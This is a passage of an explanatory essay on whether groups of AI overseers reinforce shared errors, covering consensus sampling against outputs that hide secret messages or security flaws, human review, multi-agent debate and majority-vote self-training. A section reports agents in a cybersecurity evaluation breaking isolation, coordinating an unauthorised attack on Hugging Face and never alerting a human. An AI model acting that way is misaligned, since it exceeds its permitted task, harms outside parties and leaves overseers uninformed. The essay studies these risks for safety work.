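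This is C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses, and it has the same weakness. All the systems would learn from the same human record and might share its biases, or misread it in the same way. Negozio assumes that the systems are very different but leaves it to others to work out how to make them so.

An optional safeguard in the protocol depends less on the majority. Several separate groups run in parallel, and each puts forward one candidate. Every candidate must approve the others' histories before any of them leaves its box, so a single aligned candidate could stop a release. This works because the rule keeps the systems in their boxes by default, which means the designers have in effect chosen a designated state in advance. But if all the candidates share the error, none will object.

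### Sampling only what several models would say

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses a narrower problem. An AI could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program, and inspecting the output may provably fail to reveal it. Consensus sampling compares how likely several models were to produce the output.

The designer chooses a number s of the k models as the number assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones they are. The procedure then has three steps:

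1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have produced this output. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
3. If the output fails, try again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

If three models, two of them safe, assign an output probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the two smallest average 1.5 per cent and all three average 2 per cent, so the output passes with probability 1.5/2, or 0.75. The unsafe model might produce a picture with a hidden message and assign it a probability of 30 per cent, while the safe models each assign it one in a billion. The picture then passes with a probability of about one in 100 million.

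Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output from consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to supply one. In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures and, with up to four attempts per prompt, always gave an answer. The test was deliberately easy, because the unsafe source assigned a probability of one to its own pictures.

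Safe models must also produce similar outputs often enough. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20 per cent, the chance of getting no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 12 per cent when R is 20. For long texts, even safe models may hardly overlap. This is another form of Christiano's problem with 99 good answers, since good models that choose different good outputs cannot confirm each other.

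Consensus sampling works against an error that only a few models make. If every model has learned to favor confident reports, they all assign such reports a high probability, and the reports pass. An unusually good report that only one model would write is likely to fail. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone genius might also be malicious. They also point out that some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) work on many models at once, and they write that assuming s safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk about the paper, Adam Kalai (2025) said he had no answer to how developers could obtain good models.

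The method filters outputs without changing the models, so it does not itself lock in an error, though an error could become locked in if developers trained new models on the outputs that pass. The method also has an advantage over a vote because it can decline to answer. With s set to 1, the risk bound depends only on the safest model, so one safe model among many is enough to keep the bound low. However, an unsafe model could then block every answer.

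*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that gives up this advantage to make the system more useful. It always delivers an answer and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. The method assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones. If they didn't, it might exclude the safe models instead, removing the correct dissenters as the lock-in argument predicts.

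### Human anchors and their mistakes

Both proposals need something that agreement among AI systems cannot supply, and Li and colleagues argue that people have to supply part of it. They call any point where reference information or a human-authorised standard enters a system an anchor, which is close to the word's meaning here. Data, sensors and automatic checks can all carry a standard, and people can delegate most routine checking. But for AI that serves human purposes, Li and colleagues call human judgement "an ineliminable structural requirement" in setting and revising those purposes.

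Their proposition about identical records supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that some judgements need information from outside the record, but a database or a sensor could often provide it. The argument requires a human because Li and colleagues define the goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has set. An AI might predict what that person would decide, but this would not give it the authority to decide. Readers who think AI should pursue what is good whether or not anyone authorised it will not accept this step.

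Anchors do not have to intervene constantly. Li and colleagues consider a chain of steps in which each step is right with probability p if all earlier ones were. Checks can be at most ln τ/ln p steps apart if the chance of an error-free stretch between them is to be at least τ. With p at 95 per cent and τ at 50 per cent, that means a check every 13 steps. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks, and if each one repairs an error 99 per cent of the time, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent. The calculation assumes that each check can correct the whole task. A check that corrects only one overseer in a large group does much less, because the others may undo the correction.

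People also make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Reviewers miss errors and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. They also lose practice as automation handles the ordinary cases and leaves them the hardest ones. A reviewer without the time, information or power to intervene may take the blame for a system that somebody else controls.

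To see roughly how much this matters in the polling model, suppose a human reviewer resets a random share of the overseers after each vote, but sets each one to the right value only with probability h. The table shows the share the reviewer must reset each round to overturn a wrong consensus in polls of three.

| Reviewer's accuracy h | Share to reset per round |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 12.6% |
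| 80% | 14.6% |
| 70% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 21.9% |

A reviewer who is wrong one time in five needs to make only about a third more corrections than a perfect one. Occasional human mistakes are therefore a weak objection to human anchors, as long as the mistakes are independent of one another and of the overseers' error.

Mistakes that people share with the overseers are more serious. If reviewers also find confident reports more convincing, their accuracy on that standard may be below one half, and more frequent review would then strengthen the misaligned consensus. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how well human checks work in the setup where people will use them. Measuring the effect of this shared preference would require cases where someone has independently established which reports were true.

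## Experiments on groups of language models that influence one another

Whether AI overseers would lock in a shared error depends on how they respond to one another's verdicts. Researchers have begun to measure this in groups of language models, usually called agents, that read each other's answers and revise their own without retraining.

Whether a group moves towards the right answer depends on how an agent's chance of answering correctly compares with the share of its peers that are right. If the two are always equal, the average share of right agents stays the same, as in the voter model. If the chance is higher than the share when most peers are right and lower when most are wrong, the group keeps its initial majority, as in polls of three. A group with a wrong majority moves towards the right answer only if the chance exceeds the share when most peers are wrong.

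### Debate as a fair game

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. They settle the result by majority vote, without a human judge. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of a small model and compared majority votes taken before and after discussion. The table shows the average accuracy when every copy saw all the others' answers.

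| Model | One agent alone | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting helped both Llama and Qwen, but two rounds of discussion before the vote removed part of the gain. After five rounds, Llama had lost about half of its gain and Qwen had lost all of it.

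Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why discussion might not help. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers are right. When each agent adds the five answers to its old weights, the expected weight on the right answer is 6 out of 10, which is still 60 per cent. In any one debate, four agents might be right, which would raise the probability to 70 per cent, or only two, which would lower it to 50. Over many debates, these changes cancel out.

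In general, let p be an agent's probability of being right, w its total weight and n the number of answers it sees. If those answers are also right with an average probability of p, its expected probability after the round is

(pw + pn) / (w + n) = p.

A random quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but has no expected gain from another round. In this model, an agent's probability of being right is a martingale, so discussion alone does not raise it on average.

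This conclusion follows because the agents update by counting answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer adds as much weight as a right one. The theorem therefore describes discussion without grounding. In experiments with real models, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because it makes their errors less independent. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 68 per cent of the time. If discussion brings them into complete agreement without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time.

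Choi and colleagues also tested a version of the debate with grounding. An agent that gave the right answer in any round kept it for the rest of the debate, while the others could still change their answers. After five rounds, this raised the Qwen group's average accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent, well above the accuracy of a vote without debate. But the researchers needed the answer key to decide which answers to fix.

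They then replaced the answer key with the previous round's majority answer, so that an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority. This group reached 75 per cent after five rounds, better than ordinary debate but below the 77 per cent reached by a vote without debate.

### How strongly models follow a majority

An agent reinforces whichever answer is ahead if it follows the majority more often than it would in a martingale, where each answer's expected share stays constant. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this tendency with choices that had no right answer. Each agent started with one of two opinions, assigned at random. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and then chose which opinion to hold.

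Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m is 0 in an evenly split group and 1 if everyone holds the first opinion. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. An agent chooses between the two options with equal probability when β is 0 and almost always joins the majority when β is very large. The same formula describes a simple magnet in which every cell interacts with every other. Like the magnet, the group has two phases only if β is above 1.

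The next table shows the practical effect of different values of β. The last column gives the share of anchors needed to overturn a wrong consensus if agents followed this formula on a question with a right answer. It is calculated in the same way as the thresholds for polls of random peers.

| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60 per cent majority | Anchor threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 9% |
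| 2 | 69% | 16% |
| 3.75 | 82% | 28% |

In groups of up to 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, the time to reach consensus matched the theory for β = 3.75, where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When the group is almost evenly split, an agent with this β follows the majority about as strongly as one that polls 21 random peers and adopts the most common opinion among them.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force, β, to become unanimous. Once everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of disagreeing when it next chooses. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) expected dissenters, which is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 70B can reach consensus in groups of up to about 30 agents,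 GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tested.

These limits apply to unanimity, but a phase can persist without it. With a β of 1.5, a very large group settles with about 93 per cent of its agents on one side. So a group of overseers could be too large to agree completely but still keep a wrong majority for a long time.

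More capable models generally reached consensus in larger groups. If they followed majorities as strongly when judging real cases, a group of them would need more anchors to correct it. But this experiment measured how strongly agents followed a majority when they had no other reason to prefer either opinion. A capable model might resist a majority it could see was wrong.

### Conventions among models

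In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the naming experiments with human groups to language models. The groups usually had 24 agents. In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

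All four models tested developed group-wide conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus. Once a convention had formed, the group kept it indefinitely unless something disturbed it.

Unlike the two values on a grid under Toom's rule, the names were not interchangeable. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often. After one encounter, they nearly always repeated a name that had matched their partner's and dropped one that had not. A preference for M appeared only in the third encounter. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the letters were interchangeable. As more pairs met, this asymmetry made M the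 more likely convention.

This preference strongly affected how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues first gave every agent a history of a single convention, then added agents that always used the other name. Depending on the model and on which name the group started with, the critical share ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in the group of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67 per cent. In the corresponding experiment with people, it was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

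The Llama 3.1 result is an exception to the rule that a group keeps its first majority, but it doesn't show a group finding the truth, because neither letter is correct. A similar preference among overseers could move a group out of a misaligned consensus or into one. Testing overseers one at a time might not reveal this preference, since the Llama 3.1 agents showed no clear preference between Q and M before they interacted.

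### Debates that turn right answers wrong

On questions with a right answer, agents can also offer reasons. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, of which GPT was the most accurate and Mistral the least. The groups debated for two rounds on questions from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the accuracy of the majority before and after debate in five of the groups.

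| Group | Common sense | Academic subjects | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points, and on academic subjects in seven groups. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, since each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions and has a standard error of roughly 1 to 4 points. But the decline on common-sense questions is unlikely to be due to chance, because it occurred in every group.

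The agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This alone does not mean that bad arguments persuaded them more easily than good ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right and every answer has a 10 per cent chance of switching, then on average 8 right answers become wrong and only 2 wrong answers become right.

Other results point to pressure from the majority. An agent was more likely to abandon a right answer when fewer of the other two agents shared it. Agents that kept a right answer in the first round were more likely to give it up in the second. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reliably reduce the harmful changes, which in many cases became more frequent. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Estornell and Liu in which agents in the minority tended to adopt the majority's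 answer whether or not it was right.

### When discussion finds the truth

Debate did better on mathematics, where it raised accuracy in six of the ten groups. The largest gain was in the group of one GPT and two Llama agents, which rose from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent, close to the 93.2 per cent that GPT reached alone. So in some debates, a group that started without a correct majority ended with one. Wynn and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which debate improved performance on arithmetic and strategic reasoning.

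A likely reason is that a proposed solution to a mathematics problem can be easy to check. One problem in the test is to find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same. The first charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and the second charges $25 per guest with food included. If one agent answers 10 and two answer 8, any of them can check both numbers. With 10 guests, each venue costs $250. With 8, the first costs $240 and the second $200. The outnumbered agent can therefore convince the other two.

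Being able to check an answer is a form of grounding because the result depends on whether the answer is right, not on how many agents gave it. In the earlier polling model, checking would make a listener more likely to side with one agent who is right against two who are wrong, so a right answer could spread from a small minority.

Agents cannot check an answer to a common-sense question by calculation. One example asks what reputation a product has if it doesn't last, with "wearing out" and "falling apart" among the possible answers. An agent can argue for either, and the number of agents who chose an answer may be the best clue its peers have.

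Being able to check an answer helps only if the agents check it. On the same school mathematics test, Choi and colleagues' five Qwen agents scored 94 per cent when they voted without debate but 83 per cent after five rounds of debate. On simple arithmetic, their accuracy fell from 99 to 67 per cent. An overseer that ran a calculation or a program would have a stronger reason to reject a wrong majority than one that only reread its peers' reasoning.

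Differences in knowledge may also matter. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents different roles, including doctor and psychologist, for questions on professional medicine. The agents' vote was right 82.4 per cent of the time without debate and 84.2 per cent after two rounds. The mixed groups that improved in mathematics also included a much stronger model. None of these experiments varied how easily answers could be checked while keeping the agents and the subject the same, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement checkability explains.

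### Objections during the attack on Hugging Face

The experiments so far used small groups and harmless questions. In July 2026, a much larger group formed by accident during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90 per cent joined.

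Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR, an independent research organisation, found that these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent decided not to participate. Another held back from a particularly harmful step but continued with the rest of the attack. A third noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

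METR also found a case in which one agent's objection stopped another's plan. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. One objection was enough, without a majority, because the first agent had asked for permission and treated a veto as binding.

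No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns to the message board instead. Those posts could not bring in a human anchor, because only the agents were on the board.

The case shows that a group can act wrongly even when many of its members recognise the relevant standard. It is weaker evidence that the agents were following a majority, because many might have made the same choice without hearing from the others. They had similar training and tasks. METR examined 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined, and nearly all of them expected the attack to reveal something about how the evaluation would score them. METR also relied on AI systems to classify much of the material and warns that these systems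 were often unreliable.

### Questions of value and longer runs

Among the controlled experiments, only one of the seven tests that Choi and colleagues used comes close to the value judgements an overseer would have to make. In this test, agents assess AI replies that people have already compared. The Qwen group matched the human preference 48.7 per cent of the time without debate and 50.7 per cent after five rounds. The Llama group went from 49.7 to 52.7 per cent. These small gains are little evidence about lock-in, because the groups initially did no better than choosing between two replies at random. A group needs a clear majority on one side before an experiment can show whether it keeps that majority.

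The runs were also short. The debates lasted two to five rounds, and De Marzo and colleagues usually stopped after each agent had chosen about ten times. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the change happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller committed minority might have succeeded with more time. A few rounds can show that agents move towards a majority, but not how long a wrong consensus would last if it were occasionally corrected. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may check one another's arguments more carefully or follow majorities more closely.

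A more direct test would start with a group of overseers, most of whom are wrong about a question of value for which the responsible humans have already set the standard. Researchers could then vary the number of anchors and whether the anchors give reasons, and follow the group for hundreds of rounds.

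## Training models on their own majority verdicts

When language models only discuss a question, their influence on one another ends with the conversation. Training a model on the group's verdict changes how it answers from then on, so a wrong majority can affect how the models vote in the future.

In most experiments of this kind, the group is a single model that answers the same question many times. Its answers vary because it chooses each word partly at random.

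### How the loop works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model answer a question 64 times.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
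4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model.

Nobody supplies a right answer at any point.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins the majority vote about 95 per cent of the time. Assume for illustration that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the odds of the right answer start at 2 to 3, fall to 4 to 9, then to 8 to 27, and keep falling with each round.

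| Rounds of training | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

After the first round, the right answer would win fewer than one vote in a thousand. The tipping point is one half, as in polls of three. If there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, so it can win with 20 per cent of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

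Taking more samples does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, just as adding jurors who are usually wrong does not help a jury. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by a small sample from errors that occur because the most likely answer is wrong, and show that a larger sample reduces only the first kind. They add that a developer generally cannot tell that a clear majority is wrong without outside supervision.

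The votes can also come from several models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to models that answer more consistently. Suppose three models each answer ten times. One gives the same wrong answer every time, while each of the others gives the right answer six times and four different wrong answers once each. The right answer has 12 votes and the repeated wrong one has 10. But the method multiplies each model's votes by the size of its largest group of matching answers, so the wrong answer wins by 100 to 72.

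### Gains without an answer key

Despite this, majority training often makes models much more accurate. Zuo and colleagues applied it separately to three sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC and MATH-500, and to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The table shows how often a single answer was right before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
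|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 → 40.2% | 4.6 → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6 → 68.1% | 23.3 → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 → 83.4% | 48.6 → 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1 → 27.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |

Part of the gain comes from making the model's most common answers even more common, which researchers call sharpening. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly 70, 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and give the same wrong answer to each question the rest of the time. Complete sharpening changes these rates to 100, 100 and 0 per cent. The average rises from 57 to 67 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new and no longer answers the third question correctly.

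If sharpening were the only effect, average accuracy could not exceed the share of questions whose first majority was right. For the Qwen model, that share was about 37 per cent on AIME 2024, so sharpening could account for most of the rise to 40.2 per cent. Sharpening alone could not explain the result on MATH-500. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the model's first majority was right on only 66.4 per cent of those problems, but single answers reached 83.4 per cent accuracy after training.

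Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label does less harm if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. The wrong answer 7 appears twice, the right answer 12 appears once, and the other seven answers are all different and wrong. The vote picks 7, but the seven scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so only three of the ten rewards are wrong. On AIME 2024, 92 per cent of rewards were right at the start of training, although only 37 per cent of labels were. If the wrong answers are identical, as in the example with 40 per cent right answers and 60 per cent wrong ones, a wrong label would make every reward wrong.

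### Questions that get worse while the average rises

Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on many questions, and this can happen without training. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent and a small Llama model's from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent. Yet it lowered accuracy on 57 per cent of the problems for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. Large gains on a few problems outweighed smaller losses on most of the others.

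Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through majority training. Across three models and two tests, the models' answers stayed right on 44.5 per cent of the problems and got worse on 21.6 per cent. Only 0.7 per cent of the problems went from unsolved to solved. The table shows the paper's results on MATH-500.

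| Model | Average accuracy | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9 → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the last two columns is uneven, because a problem counts as newly learned only if the model could not solve it before. Accuracy also cannot have fallen to zero on every problem that got worse. If it had, Llama's average could not have exceeded 46 per cent.

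Few of these losses were reversed, however. On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58 per cent of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. While the winning answers were still changing often, about 41 per cent of Llama's responses were right, compared with 3 per cent after the votes settled. Qwen3-4B largely avoided these losses because its majority was already right on most problems.

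### Why some wrong majorities are repaired

Majority training can also correct answers to questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from resampling the unchanged model. About 4 per cent of the majority answers that were initially right became wrong.

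Wilson and colleagues explain this by the fact that all questions share the model's parameters. Each training step combined adjustments from 256 questions, and they estimate that a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label on one question therefore has little effect by itself. In the first step, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined adjustment was expected to make the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them.

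The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. The sum of 100 equal-sized adjustments is 100 times as large as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about ten times as large if their directions are unrelated. The errors in Wilson and colleagues' majority labels were almost unrelated, while the adjustments from correct labels shared a direction, so the correct labels dominated.

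They tested this by reversing some of the rewards based on the true answers. In one version, they reversed randomly chosen rewards. In the other, they marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, as a judge who favoured short answers might. The table shows how closely the direction of the resulting adjustment matched that of the adjustment from true answers. A value of 1 means the directions were the same, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative value means they were partly opposite. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

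| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors made the adjustment smaller but left its direction unchanged. The same number of errors that followed a common rule could reverse it.

These results are compatible with the losses that Lin and colleagues found, because the two experiments differed in how much they repeated questions. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same small tests, so a wrong label could affect training on the same question many times. Wilson and colleagues' run used less than a quarter of its 29,000 problems, and they warn that errors may accumulate if training returns to the same problems. Both effects appeared when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems, almost all with a wrong first majority. Those majorities stayed wrong, but the model improved on two other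 tests.

Training on true answers still gave better results. On MATH-500, 20 steps of majority training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But the accuracy of the majority verdict rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from training on true answers. Majority training thus achieved most of the improvement that sharpening can provide, but only about a quarter of the improvement in verdicts that true answers gave. Wilson and colleagues did full training runs on only one model, and the runs were short. They also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

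### Agreement on an answer nobody started with

Longer training can also destroy correct majorities. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on other tests as it had been before training. With two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched the peak from training on true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about three quarters of the accuracy eventually achieved with true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to improve accuracy.

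After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Repeating an answer earns the highest possible reward, because a model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself. The collapsed model in *Co-rewarding* (2025) also repeated a wrong final answer, but most of its reasoning stayed orderly, and its performance on other kinds of tasks changed little.

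A language model trained on its own majority verdicts can collapse to one answer for every question, even if it starts out mostly right. The votes on different questions change the same parameters, so training on one question can affect the answers to others. The simple voting models do not predict this collapse because they describe a grid of memory cells, where a vote about one stored bit does not affect a vote about another.

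He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every method they tested that draws its rewards from the model's own outputs. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training led to failures in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to almost every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that training then stopped changing the model, because samples that all agree earn the same reward and none becomes more likely than another. The model would therefore keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

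Keeping the labels fixed also prevented the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues generated the majority labels once, from the original model, and trained on them throughout. This worked about as well as updating the labels and was more stable. However, fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes and may become less useful as the model changes. After 20 steps in Wilson and colleagues' run, the original model's labels provided only 63 per cent of the useful part of the adjustment, while the current model's labels provided 98 per cent, although the two sets were almost equally accurate.

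### Caution without outside information

Some methods try to avoid wrong majorities without outside information. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the most common answer only if it makes up at least 37.5 per cent of responses and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, ordinary majority training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 10.1 to at most 14.5 per cent before it declined. Their method reached 41.6 per cent. With a smaller Qwen model, it did slightly worse than ordinary majority training on the same test.

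This protects against weak majorities, but a wrong answer that leads by 60 per cent of the samples to 40 would easily pass both thresholds. Lin and colleagues instead give small rewards to minority answers while the winning answer is still changing, and reduce training on questions where a wrong majority seems likely to have formed. With Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60 to 28 per cent. The method preserves correct minority answers for longer, but it also preserves persistent wrong ones.

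### What outside checks change

A small number of trusted answers can show when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, about 170 problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, were enough to find a stopping point close to the model's peak performance. Accuracy on several other tests peaked at about the same time. The known answers grounded only the decision to stop and did not correct the majority votes used as labels, so the model could still get worse on questions with a wrong majority before that point.

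Removing wrong majorities from training has a more direct effect. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) compared training on all majority answers with training only on questions whose majority answer matched the true one. The unfiltered run improved and then declined severely, while filtering kept errors from feeding back into training. This supports the view that wrong majorities cause much of the damage, but perfect filtering requires already knowing the right answers.

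In practice, the filter would make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and only accepted answers vote. In the example with 40 per cent right answers, the right answer wins a large vote if 0.4a is greater than 0.6b, so a must be more than 1.5 times b. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones meets this condition. After five rounds of unchecked training, only 8 per cent of answers are right, and a must be more than 11 times b. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of right answers could then accept no more than about 7 per cent of wrong ones.

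Trusted labels also work best early. If someone replaces the vote with the right label, two rounds at the start are enough to make the right answer the majority, and the vote then reinforces it. After five rounds without trusted labels, it takes seven rounds with them. This assumes that the model still sometimes gives the right answer. If none of its samples match the trusted label, they all get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from them.

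The same problem limits any verifier that only chooses among existing answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) had three models answer 150 questions 16 times each. The majority answer was right in 78.4 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43 per cent of the time. Even a perfect verifier choosing among these responses could therefore raise accuracy only to 87.7 per cent.

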